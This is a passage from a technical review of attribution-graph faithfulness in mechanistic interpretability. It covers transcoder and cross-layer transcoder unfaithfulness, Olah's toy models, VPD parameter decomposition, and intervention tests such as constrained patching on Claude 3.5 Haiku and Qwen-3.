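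Hanna and Ameisen used *circuit-tracer*, which has a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. With 100 active features per position, a 75-token prompt reaches this limit. The documentation doesn't explain how features beyond the limit affect the scores.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a greedy procedure for long prompts. It starts at the output, computes the edges into the nodes that currently seem most influential, updates its estimates of influence and repeats until it has explored a set number of nodes. Unexplored nodes count as errors. Early estimates can be too low, since a node may act mainly through others that the procedure hasn't explored yet. In the small graph, the estimate of A's influence is 0.25 until the procedure explores C, then rises to 0.55.

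*DifFRACT* uses a similar procedure with a budget of 1,000 backward passes, although a full graph for an image feature would need on the order of 10,000. It combines the contributions of unexplored features into "truncation-error" nodes, separate from the transcoders' errors. A reader can then tell whether a target is poorly explained because the budget was too small or because the transcoders were inaccurate.

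To test the effect of the budget, the researchers built graphs for 30 targets with 500 and with 1,500 passes. The larger budget improved the predictions only slightly, raising the average rank correlation from 0.658 to 0.691, but it roughly doubled the number of nodes left to interpret after pruning, from 317 to 652. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra nodes would have changed anyone's account of the mechanism.

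### Whether an explanation survives a different threshold

No published study seems to have tested whether researchers would draw the same conclusions from the same graph pruned at different thresholds. The four versions of the acronym graph come closest, since readers can compare them by eye, but Ameisen and colleagues report only each version's size and completeness score.

Checking whether an explanation holds at several thresholds would be useful, but passing that test wouldn't prove the explanation right. Under the pseudocode's rule, any threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 leaves the small graph with the same three nodes, and a threshold of 0.95 adds only R2. A appears to be C's only input throughout this range, so a researcher who checked several thresholds within it would find that conclusion stable. At 0.96, one of the two missing inputs returns without the other, and C's visible input changes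 from the correct 3 to either 2 or 4. The threshold must be 1 for the graph to show both that B inhibits C and that an unexplained input offsets this inhibition.

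## When the transcoder reproduces the output by different steps

A graph can have exact edges, small error nodes and no pruning, and still describe a computation that the original model doesn't perform. A transcoder is trained to predict MLP outputs with few active features, and it may learn to do this through different steps than the MLP uses. Error nodes don't reveal this difference, because they measure only how far the predicted outputs are from the real ones.

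Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, traces the problem to the switch from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder's description of a state is valid if its features make sense and add up to that state. A transcoder can produce the right output and still misdescribe the computation, because different procedures can produce the same result, as different sorting algorithms do. Olah thinks a transcoder can diverge only so far, because it has to match the model after every layer. Two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably be the same program. But a transcoder can still use a different mechanism within a layer.

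### Memorizing a repeated input

Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, which takes two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each coordinate in the training data is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the formula's two features per coordinate.

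Olah then made a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds the following to the output:

$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^{\top}x - b)$$

This "datapoint feature" detects *p* and outputs the answer for it. The sparsity penalty favors this solution because it needs only the datapoint feature to be active on *p*, while the correct solution needs three active features. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determines whether such features form. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates also changed so that they no longer activate on *p*.

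Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the difference. Suppose, for example, that λ = 1 and *b* = 2. On *p*, the first three coordinates add up to 3, so the datapoint feature activates at 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1), which is correct. On most other inputs the sum is below 2, so the datapoint feature is off and the ordinary features give the right answer. The error on a test set from the same distribution would therefore be low too.

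The difference appears just beside *p*. If the first coordinate falls to 0.9, the original layer's output is (0.9, 1, 1). The transcoder's is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), assuming the ordinary features are still off, because the datapoint feature treats the three coordinates as a unit. The Jacobians at *p*, restricted to these coordinates, show the same thing:

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

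An attribution graph for *p* would have edges from all three coordinates into one feature and from that feature to all three outputs. The edges would be exact and the error node would be zero, but the original layer never combines the coordinates.

Language models memorize some texts, and a faithful transcoder should have datapoint features for those texts. But the absolute-value layer hasn't memorized any data, so the datapoint feature here is an artifact of the transcoder's training.

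*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found a milder mismatch in a test model built with known features. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was 0.01, but its features' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true vectors. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465, so transcoders may still be the better choice.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. The extra penalty is the squared difference between the two matrices, summed over all entries. Computing full Jacobians for a large layer would take far too much computation, so he multiplies both by a random vector *v* and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average:

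$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = K\;\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|_2^2$$

where *K* is a constant. In the toy problem, this removed the datapoint feature. The features for the three affected coordinates remained slightly rotated from their ideal directions, so the repair was good but not perfect.

A transcoder can also improve the match between Jacobians artificially by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features hardly activate, so they add little to a penalty on activation size, but they have steep slopes when they do. Olah found that a penalty closer to counting active features reduces this problem.

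Superposition is a reason not to aim for a transcoder that perfectly matches the Jacobian of a real model's MLP. If the MLP spreads a concept over ten neurons that also help represent other things, activating the concept produces one large component in the Jacobian and, by Olah's rough reasoning, nine small ones that belong to the other concepts. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would copy the nine side effects along with the main component. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like early results from a lab meeting.

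Still, researchers can use the Jacobian to check transcoders already in use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians for Gemma 3 4B, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. The similarity was about 0.3 for the layer 22 transcoder, compared with 0.58 for the two 3×3 matrices above.

Nearly all of that similarity came from "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match a single MLP neuron. These features alone gave about the same similarity of 0.3, while the other features gave about 0.05. The other features were also less reproducible. When the researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point, most of the features that both learned were neuron features. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both.

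Superposition could explain part of the low similarity, and a Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes. But if most features of a transcoder depend on its random starting point, they can't all correspond to fixed parts of the MLP. They may still represent real concepts. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, transcoder features fired on the right phrase 76% of the time and single neurons almost never did. The transcoder seems better at representing what is in the text than at reproducing how the MLP responds to it.

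### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom than a per-layer transcoder to reproduce the output by different steps, because its early features can supply the outputs of later layers directly. In Olah's comparison, the program's memory would look correct after every step even though the later contents were computed at the start.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small model to show that this can happen. (The machine learning conference ICML lists the paper, but the entry has only a title and abstract, with no indication of whether it belongs to the main program or a workshop.) The model computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The researchers set the weights by hand.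 The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has a single neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If *a* and *c* are true and *b* and *d* are false, then *e* and *g* are 1, and *i* = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one of the XORs is true, *i* is 0. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

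Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table for both layers. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the correct values of *e* to *h* and of *i*. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and canceled the corresponding values. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the model perfectly, but their second-layer features read *e* to *h*, as the real neuron does.

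On the example input, a graph from the CLT would lead from the inputs through first-layer features to *i*, with no edge from *e* or *g* to *i*. This graph misses that *i* depends on *e* in the original model. Removing *e* from the stream between the layers lowers *i* to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 in the original model, but leaves it at 1 in the CLT's version, because there *i* comes from features that read *a* to *d*.

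The sparsity penalty favors the lookup table. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, an active feature with activation $a_i$ costs

$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\,\|\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i\big)$$

where $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}$ is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. Joining *N* vectors of equal length multiplies the length by $\sqrt{N}$, not *N*. Suppose *c*, λ and the activation are all 1. A feature that writes one vector of length 1 costs 0.76, and a feature that writes such a vector to each of four layers costs 0.96. Four separate features would cost 3.05. In CLTs that simply limit the number of active features, the extra vectors cost nothing at all.

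A shallow computation usually needs far more features than a deep one, but the penalty applies only to active features, so a long lookup table incurs little penalty if each input uses only a few rows. The size of the dictionary limits this shortcut, since four yes-or-no inputs have 16 combinations and 40 have about a trillion. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger problems, which would force a CLT to learn intermediate steps.

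### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on GPT-2 Small under matched conditions, with 10,000 features per layer. The per-layer transcoders had a similar number of active features in every layer, while the CLT often had over three times as many in its first layer as in later ones.

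They then compared graphs for a few dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, using existing transcoders of both types. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution to the top logit grew about evenly with depth. With the CLT, almost all of it came from the first two layers.

The argument about sparsity predicts both results, but a CLT that works as intended should also produce them, because it is meant to represent persistent information once, in the layer where that information first appears. The concentration in early layers is therefore not enough to distinguish a skipped step from a harmless merger.

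*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also finds that, in two open CLTs, the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across layers and models. The paper tentatively interprets this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But this evidence has the same ambiguity. Each neuron belongs to one layer, so a feature that correctly represents something several layers compute together wouldn't match a single neuron either.

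The most concrete case is the MIT license, a standard software license that Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features support this prediction. One promotes all forms of "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, general grammar contributes much of the prediction, and memorization supplies the particular verb.

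Lange and colleagues tested the grammar features in other texts. The features fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing the features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and suppressing them in an invented license had a similar effect.

They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph. The graph's "sell" features get their input mainly from features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or fire on almost everything. A reader of this graph would conclude that the model simply looks the answer up.

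The two graphs can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't settle which one is. Suppressing the grammar features shows that their directions affect the output in the original model, but not that the model relies on them to produce "sell" in the license. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT might be correct and the per-layer features spurious. A license is also an unusually difficult test because licenses recur in many documents, and Olah's toy model suggests that repetition combined with sparsity pressure can make a transcoder memorize a text whether or not the model did. Lange and colleagues had also found that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, though they couldn't explain why, so the grammar features may be missing because of ordinary reconstruction error.

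Readers of the paper raised similar doubts. One thought the license case might show only that this CLT had missed this feature. The reply was that the training loss encourages such omissions and that more case studies are coming.

Some readers objected to the toy model. One asked whether the missing step matters, given that a single layer could compute the whole function. Another wanted to see inputs, such as values between −1 and 1, on which the CLT's outputs are wrong, because unfaithfulness seemed to matter only if it led to false predictions. Lange and colleagues answered that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still compute it by different steps, as repeated addition and long multiplication do.

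The effect of removing *e* partly reconciles these positions. The CLT and the original produce the same outputs on all 16 allowed inputs, but they give different predictions about a change inside the network. Attribution graphs are supposed to support this kind of prediction, so the missing step matters for circuit tracing, even to someone who cares only about predictions.

### Merging repeated features

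Researchers adopted the CLT for the same freedom that lets it skip steps. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs by average path length, the average number of edges on the paths from a token embedding to the output, weighted by each path's influence. In the small graph used earlier, the token *e* reaches the logit by one path of two edges and two paths of three, and the weighted average is 2.6. The earlier averages of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders come from the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

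Much of the difference on such prompts comes from amplification, the repetition across layers that CLTs were designed to merge. The per-layer graph for this prompt contains a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT replaces with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read and less likely to have a gap, which would stop a researcher from tracing the path further back. If each of the seven steps had a 90% chance of having a feature in the dictionary, the whole path would be complete only 48% of the time.

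The same pair of graphs also shows the drawback. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other through successive layers. No signal travels backward, because each feature in the loop acts on the other concept's features in later layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this loop. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model contains it, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here. The "if" is necessary because the per-layer graph also comes from a substitute for the model, not from direct observations of it.

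Lange and colleagues suggest a way to separate legitimate mergers from skipped steps. In a legitimate merger, several layers add to the same feature and together act like one large MLP. In a multi-step circuit, a later layer reads what an earlier one wrote and turns it into something else. This leads to two tests:

- **Direction.** If the earlier layer writes in a direction nearly at right angles to the later layer's output, the later layer has probably computed something new.
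- **Intervention.** A researcher blocks the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. If the behavior survives, the layers were contributing in parallel. If it fails, the later layer depended on the earlier one.

The XOR model fails both tests for a merger, since *e* and *i* have separate directions and *i* falls to 0 without *e*. Amplification is harder to classify because a layer that amplifies a Copenhagen signal has to read it first. Blocking that input would weaken the result even though the layer computes nothing new, so the intervention alone would make a harmless merger look like a skipped step. The direction test could give the same wrong result if the model represents Copenhagen in different directions at different depths, so it makes sense to use both tests.

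Both tests also need a candidate for the missing step, which the CLT's graph doesn't provide. A researcher can look for candidates in a per-layer graph of the same prompt, or check for layers where the original neurons are clearly active but the CLT has hardly any active features.

### Training for faithfulness

Lange and colleagues suggest two fixes that would change only the constraints on a CLT's decoder vectors. The first is to penalize the length of each vector separately, so that a feature that writes to four layers incurs about the same penalty as four features. The second is to let a feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model with a limit of five, this would cut the number of layer-to-layer decoders from 3,240 to about 400 and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within its five layers. They had not tested either idea. A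 reader who had tried the separate penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across the layers.

Another approach is to change where training starts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* initializes each encoder vector to the direction of an MLP neuron, plus some noise, instead of a random direction. After training on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 92% of features had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. But many features in some of the paper's transcoders stay close to where they start, so the higher figure may partly reflect the starting point and isn't by itself evidence of a more faithful transcoder.

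*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to describe how a model trained for reasoning differs from its base model. To test whether original and substitute layers are interchangeable, it swaps various subsets of the reasoning model's layers for their substitutes. Training includes an extra term, the "bridging loss". Without it, the substitute's internal states still had a low error, but the mixed models' predictions diverged much more from the original's, so matching the states was not enough to make the layers work together.

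Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give up transcoders altogether. They argue that a function of a different form from the original network will always be hard to relate to the parameters that do the computing. Their method, VPD, splits each of the model's weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, much like a transcoder feature, but the model's own nonlinearities stay in place. A correction term makes the sum of the pieces exact. A second network estimates how important each piece is on a given input, and training lowers these estimates so that few pieces count as necessary.

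Faithfulness requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed, fully or partially. Only testing the removal of all of them at once would be too weak. In the small graph, B and R1 would both seem unimportant under that test, although removing R1 alone switches C off. There are too many combinations to try, so VPD trains on random ones and on ones chosen by an adversary, an optimization procedure that searches for the removals that change the output most.

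Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token position. With standard training, VPD lost less accuracy than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. This comparison favored VPD because it is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained on each layer's output. When all the methods were trained on the same objectives, VPD's advantage disappeared, although it still did better than the transcoders on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

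Its robustness also has limits. When the adversary had 20 steps to choose what to remove, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 with 80 steps and 25 with 160, when the two models' predictions had little in common. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a faithful decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but they haven't established how much robustness is enough.

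## Testing graphs by intervening on the original model

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the original model, so researchers test the graph by changing something inside the original and checking whether the effects match. If the graph shows that feature A activates feature C and that C raises a word's logit, removing A from the original model should weaken C and make the word less likely. Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs mainly to generate such hypotheses and rely on interventions to confirm them.

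The original model contains neurons, not transcoder features, so a researcher can't switch a feature off directly. Instead, they take the vector that the feature would have written and subtract it from the MLP's output. This is simple with per-layer transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen multiply the feature's decoder vector by the desired change in activation and add the result to the MLP's output while the model runs. The intervention is more complicated with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) because its features write to many layers.

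### Removing a cross-layer feature only once

Subtracting a feature's decoder vector at every layer it writes to, while the model runs, can remove the same effect twice. A later MLP's output may depend on an earlier MLP's output. If so, removing the earlier output also removes the later one, and subtracting the later decoder vector removes it again.

Suppose layer 1 writes a signal of size 1, and the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 each copy the signal in the residual stream. Layer 2 reads 1 and writes 1. Layer 3 reads the sum, 2, and writes 2, so the total is 4. A CLT can reproduce this with a single layer 1 feature whose decoder vectors have sizes 1, 1 and 2. Removing the feature should reduce the signal to 0.

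| | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 writes | Layer 3 writes | Total signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Subtracting at every layer during the run | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Constrained patching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, layer 2 has no signal to copy, and the subtraction lowers its output to −1. Layer 3 copies this −1 and then loses another 2. The signal changes by 8 instead of 4, and the excess would grow with every further layer.

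Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which fixes the MLP outputs in advance:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, MLP outputs and feature activations.
2. Choose a feature *s*, a range of layers, and a factor *M* by which to multiply the feature's activation. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and −1 flips its sign.
3. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, add the resulting change to the recorded MLP output $y_0^{\ell}$:

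$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y_0^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,\text{dec}_s^{\ell}$$

4. Run the model again with these outputs in place and the attention patterns frozen.
5. Let the original MLPs after the range respond as usual, and compare the later features and the logits with their recorded values.

The patch can't have indirect effects within its own range. If it covers layers 1 to 5, it may change the input to a feature in layer 3, but the MLP outputs in layers 4 and 5 are fixed and can't respond. The range therefore has to end before the last layers. If it covered the whole model, no MLP would respond, and the experiment wouldn't test how the model reacts.

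The alternative, iterative patching, does include indirect effects within the range. It recomputes each feature that reads from a patched layer, decodes its new value and continues to the next layer. At the end of the range, it puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model. Ameisen and colleagues consider this less suitable for validating a graph because the perturbation is less precise, and repeated encoding and decoding can make errors cascade. The method is also partly circular, because the experiment should test the accuracy of the transcoders, but they determine how the model responds within the range.

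### Which claims an intervention can refute

Constrained patching can hardly fail to confirm a direct edge, because no MLP has to respond. If the target *t* reads the residual stream right after the patched range, and we ignore normalization, its preactivation changes by

$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,a_s\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t}\text{enc}_t^{\top}\,J_{\ell}\,\text{dec}_s^{\ell} = (M-1)\,A_{s\to t}$$

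With *M* = 0, this is the edge weight with its sign reversed, so the experiment only computes the edge a second time. It would succeed even if the feature's decoder vectors were random, because the edge and the patch would use the same random vectors. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation is guaranteed when the patch ends at the target's layer.

The effects after the target can show that the graph is wrong. In the small graph used earlier, removing A is guaranteed to lower C's preactivation from 3 to 0. The graph also implies that the logit will fall from 4 to 1. A drop of 1 comes from losing A's direct edge, which is also nearly guaranteed. The other 2 come from C switching off, and the original model will reproduce this part only if its MLP stops writing what C's decoder vector represents. If the logit fell only to 3, the graph would be wrong about C.

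This second effect is visible only if the patch ends before C's layer. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the acronym example, where most of the influence of the "Analytics" features passes through groups in layer 13 and above. They predicted that extending the patch would increase its effect on the "DAG" logit until the effect leveled off before layer 13. Extending it further would shrink the effect, because the patch would start to fix the outputs of the layers that carry the influence.

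A test that freezes attention can't find influence that works through attention. In the earlier example where the feature *x* directs an attention head, removing *x* while attention is frozen would leave the head's output unchanged. The result would match the graph, which also shows no effect from *x*, but only because the test and the graph leave out the same mechanism.

### Changing one digit of a sum

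Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 is a good test because it has paths that an intervention can separate. One path computes the last digit using the lookup feature for 6 and 9. Others estimate the size of the result, for example from features for "about 30" and "about 59", and lead to features for sums near 92. The paths meet in features for 95.

Ameisen and colleagues flipped the sign of each group of features in turn and measured the effects on later groups and on the answer. Suppressing either last-digit group suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate-size features had the reverse effect. These results cover effects across several steps, not only direct edges, and show which later features stay unaffected.

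Suppressing the "ends in 6" features also changed the answer, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The 9 in the tens place fits the intact estimate of size, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same explanation, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. But Haiku answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such digit patterns.

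Both answers still support the claim that the two paths are separate, because the tens digit stayed the same while the last digit changed. The idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself has much less support, because if all nine wrong last digits were equally likely, at least one of two experiments would match this idea about 21% of the time.

Interventions further along the paths had less specific effects on the answer. Flipping the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over about five numbers. Flipping the features for sums ending in 95 spread the answers over a wider range, perhaps because the features for sums near 92 still restricted the answer.

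The two paths to "basketball" in the Michael Jordan example were largely separate too. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" features affected the other group much less than it affected the "basketball" logit. If one group acted mainly through the other, suppressing the first should have suppressed the second.

### Grouped features, strong steering and the choice of layer

Most experiments in the case studies change whole supernodes and check only whether later groups and logits move in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse, because the graph also predicts the size of each effect for each feature. Researchers group features because many with similar roles are active at once, and each contributes only part of the mechanism. But a successful test of a group doesn't show that every feature in it plays the role its label suggests, or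 that the edge weights are accurate.

Researchers also tend to do more than remove features, because setting them to zero often changes the output too little. Instead, they set the features to negative multiples of their original values. When they add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often use an activation well above its typical level. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strength somewhat ad hoc. They suspect they need the extra strength because an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, even if the features play the role shown in the graph. For instance, a patch over a limited range of layers can't reproduce a cross-layer feature's entire effect.

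In the acronym example, suppressing "say \_A" at a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, but at −5 the effect was visible. A weak effect at −1 was expected, because this supernode has only one feature and acts on the logit indirectly. But a factor of −5 changes the feature by six times its original activation and makes it negative, which a real feature's activation can't be. The experiment shows that this direction in the residual stream can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence of how much the feature contributed at its normal strength.

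Hanna and Ameisen found that strong steering can also damage the text. They looked for features that promote a specific word, such as "night", several tokens ahead, and boosted them to 3, 5 or 7 times their original values while the model continued fragments of children's stories. This sometimes led to natural phrases such as "in the night", but steering too hard could make the model use the word where it didn't fit, or produce only that word. Even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, were coherent, and had changed the preceding words to suit it.

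Researchers can also choose the layer at which an intervention ends. In the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues tried different end layers for each supernode and reported the one that suppressed the logit most. They had reason to vary the end layer, because a range that is too short misses some of the layers a feature writes to, a range that is too long blocks the later steps, and the best range differs between supernodes. But choosing the largest effect makes the intervention look stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance. A fair control would run the same search over layers for randomly chosen features.

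Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found that measures of a circuit's faithfulness were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers removed its components.

### Predicting the effect of every removal

A more systematic test removes every feature in a graph, not just those in an interesting path. Ameisen and colleagues did this on 20 prompts. They removed one feature at a time with constrained patching over various ranges of layers, and used the KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. Then they compared three ways to predict the size of that change:

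- the feature's influence on the output, which counts all its paths through the graph;
- the weight of its direct edge to the logit;
- its activation.

Influence predicted the effects best, followed by the direct edge and then the activation, as measured by correlations between logarithms, averaged over the prompts. Paths with several steps therefore contain useful information about the original model, which supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep. The comparison doesn't test whether a feature raises or lowers a particular logit, because influence and KL divergence both ignore signs.

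The researchers also tested pairs of features, again using 20 prompts. They removed each source feature, this time from its own layer and the next two, and measured how much the activation of each later target feature changed as a fraction of its original value, again ignoring signs. Across pairs, this change had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the source's influence on the target in the graph. Relatively few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or a small influence and a large effect.

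This correlation is good evidence that graphs can rank effects on later features, and because the range was fixed, it doesn't rely on selecting the best layer for each feature. But it includes targets for which agreement is essentially guaranteed. When a target is within the three patched layers or immediately after them, no original MLP has yet responded to the intervention, so the measured effect is essentially the direct edge. A correlation restricted to more distant targets would be a stricter test. *DifFRACT* found somewhat lower rank correlations for image generators.

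### How the two models diverge after a change

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. They froze attention patterns in both models, made the same change to each at one token position, and measured how each model's internal state changed at every later layer.

The researchers intervened on the original model by adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random vector, or changing a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the last method the most realistic because a random vector may affect directions the model hardly uses, while encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

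One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Across layers and kinds of change, the similarity one layer later was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

The relationship between the two measures helps to interpret them. Let *q* be the change in the original model and *p* the change in its substitute, and suppose the squared error is divided by the squared length of *q*. If *r* is the length of *p* relative to *q*, and cos θ is their cosine similarity, then

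$$\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{\|q\|^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta$$

If the two changes are equally long, a similarity of 0.8 gives an error of 0.4. The smallest possible error is 0.36, when *p* is 80% as long as *q*. So one layer later, a wrong direction can account for nearly all the error. This calculation is only approximate because it uses averages. For comparison, a substitute that predicted no change would have an error of 1.

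As the discrepancies compounded over further layers, the directions of the two changes gradually diverged, and their lengths diverged far more. If the similarity were still 0.8 but the substitute's change were three times too long, the error would be 5.2, much worse than predicting no change. Ameisen and colleagues describe the effect on magnitudes as potentially "catastrophically detrimental". They suspect the frozen normalization denominators are the cause. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream longer also increases the denominator, which scales the stream back down before it enters the next layer, but the local replacement model lacks this correction.

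Larger dictionaries didn't solve the problem, as cosine similarity was largely the same for CLTs of different sizes, possibly declining slightly in the largest, and errors in magnitude grew with size. Reconstruction error fell as the dictionaries grew, so it can be misleading to judge a CLT by that error alone. Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarity close to that of CLTs and lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest ones errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may benefit from shorter paths through the replacement model.

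These results seem to conflict with the successful case studies, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. This is probably partly because the case studies are a weaker test. A case study can succeed if suppressing a group of features lowers the activity of a later group and the right logit, even when the predicted size of the effect is far off. The overall comparison requires the whole internal state to change in the right direction and by the right amount. In that comparison, predictions a few layers ahead are much more accurate than predictions across the whole model. Freezing attention in both models also makes agreement easier, because it removes any disagreement that attention would have caused.

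### Planning features and random controls

Hanna and Ameisen's study of planning in Qwen-3 models includes two controls that the Haiku case studies lack. The study isn't a fully independent check, because Ameisen also led *Circuit Tracing* and the project was part of Anthropic's fellowship program. But the models and transcoders are public, so others can repeat the experiments.

In the main task, the model continues a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". To choose correctly, it has to anticipate the noun, here "accountant". The dataset has 458 descriptions, 105 of which require "an". In each graph, a program selected as planning features those that were active on the last token and either promoted the expected noun or were strongly associated with it in other texts.

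The researchers set these features to zero when the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five when it had answered wrongly. On descriptions that require "an", zeroing the features made the correct article less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Neither intervention had much effect on descriptions that require "a". Hanna and Ameisen infer that planning matters mainly when a model has to override its preference for the more common article.

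Influence computed from the graphs shows an asymmetry similar to the one in the model's behavior and the interventions. When a model correctly chose "an", a larger share of the total influence tended to pass through the planning features than when it failed. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

As a control, the researchers repeated the interventions on the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Setting these to zero occasionally reduced performance, but multiplying them by five didn't improve it. The improvement therefore depends on which active features are boosted.

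The other control separates direct from indirect effects. An "accountant" feature might raise the logit of "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all other features. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features now harmed performance as often as it helped. Most of the benefit must therefore pass through later features, such as those labeled "say a/an" in the graph. This is a stronger test than confirming the first edge, because these later effects aren't guaranteed.

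Similar tasks had mixed results. In one, a model must write "is" or "are" before the number of animals left in a short subtraction problem. Over 360 examples, interventions on features for the coming number worked for "is", the less common answer. But in a Spanish task with 411 descriptions, where the model chooses between the articles "el" and "la", changing the planning features had little effect. The researchers found few planning features there and suggest that the models' limited ability in Spanish may be the reason. The models may instead represent the coming noun in a way the transcoders failed to capture, and the test can't show which explanation is right.

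Interventions can also narrow an interpretation suggested by a graph. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete rhyming couplets and found features for the required rhyme at the end of the first line. They suppressed these features by multiplying them by −3, and added features for a different rhyme at seven times their original strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they ordinarily rhyme correctly about 60% of the time. These features clearly affect the last word of the next line.

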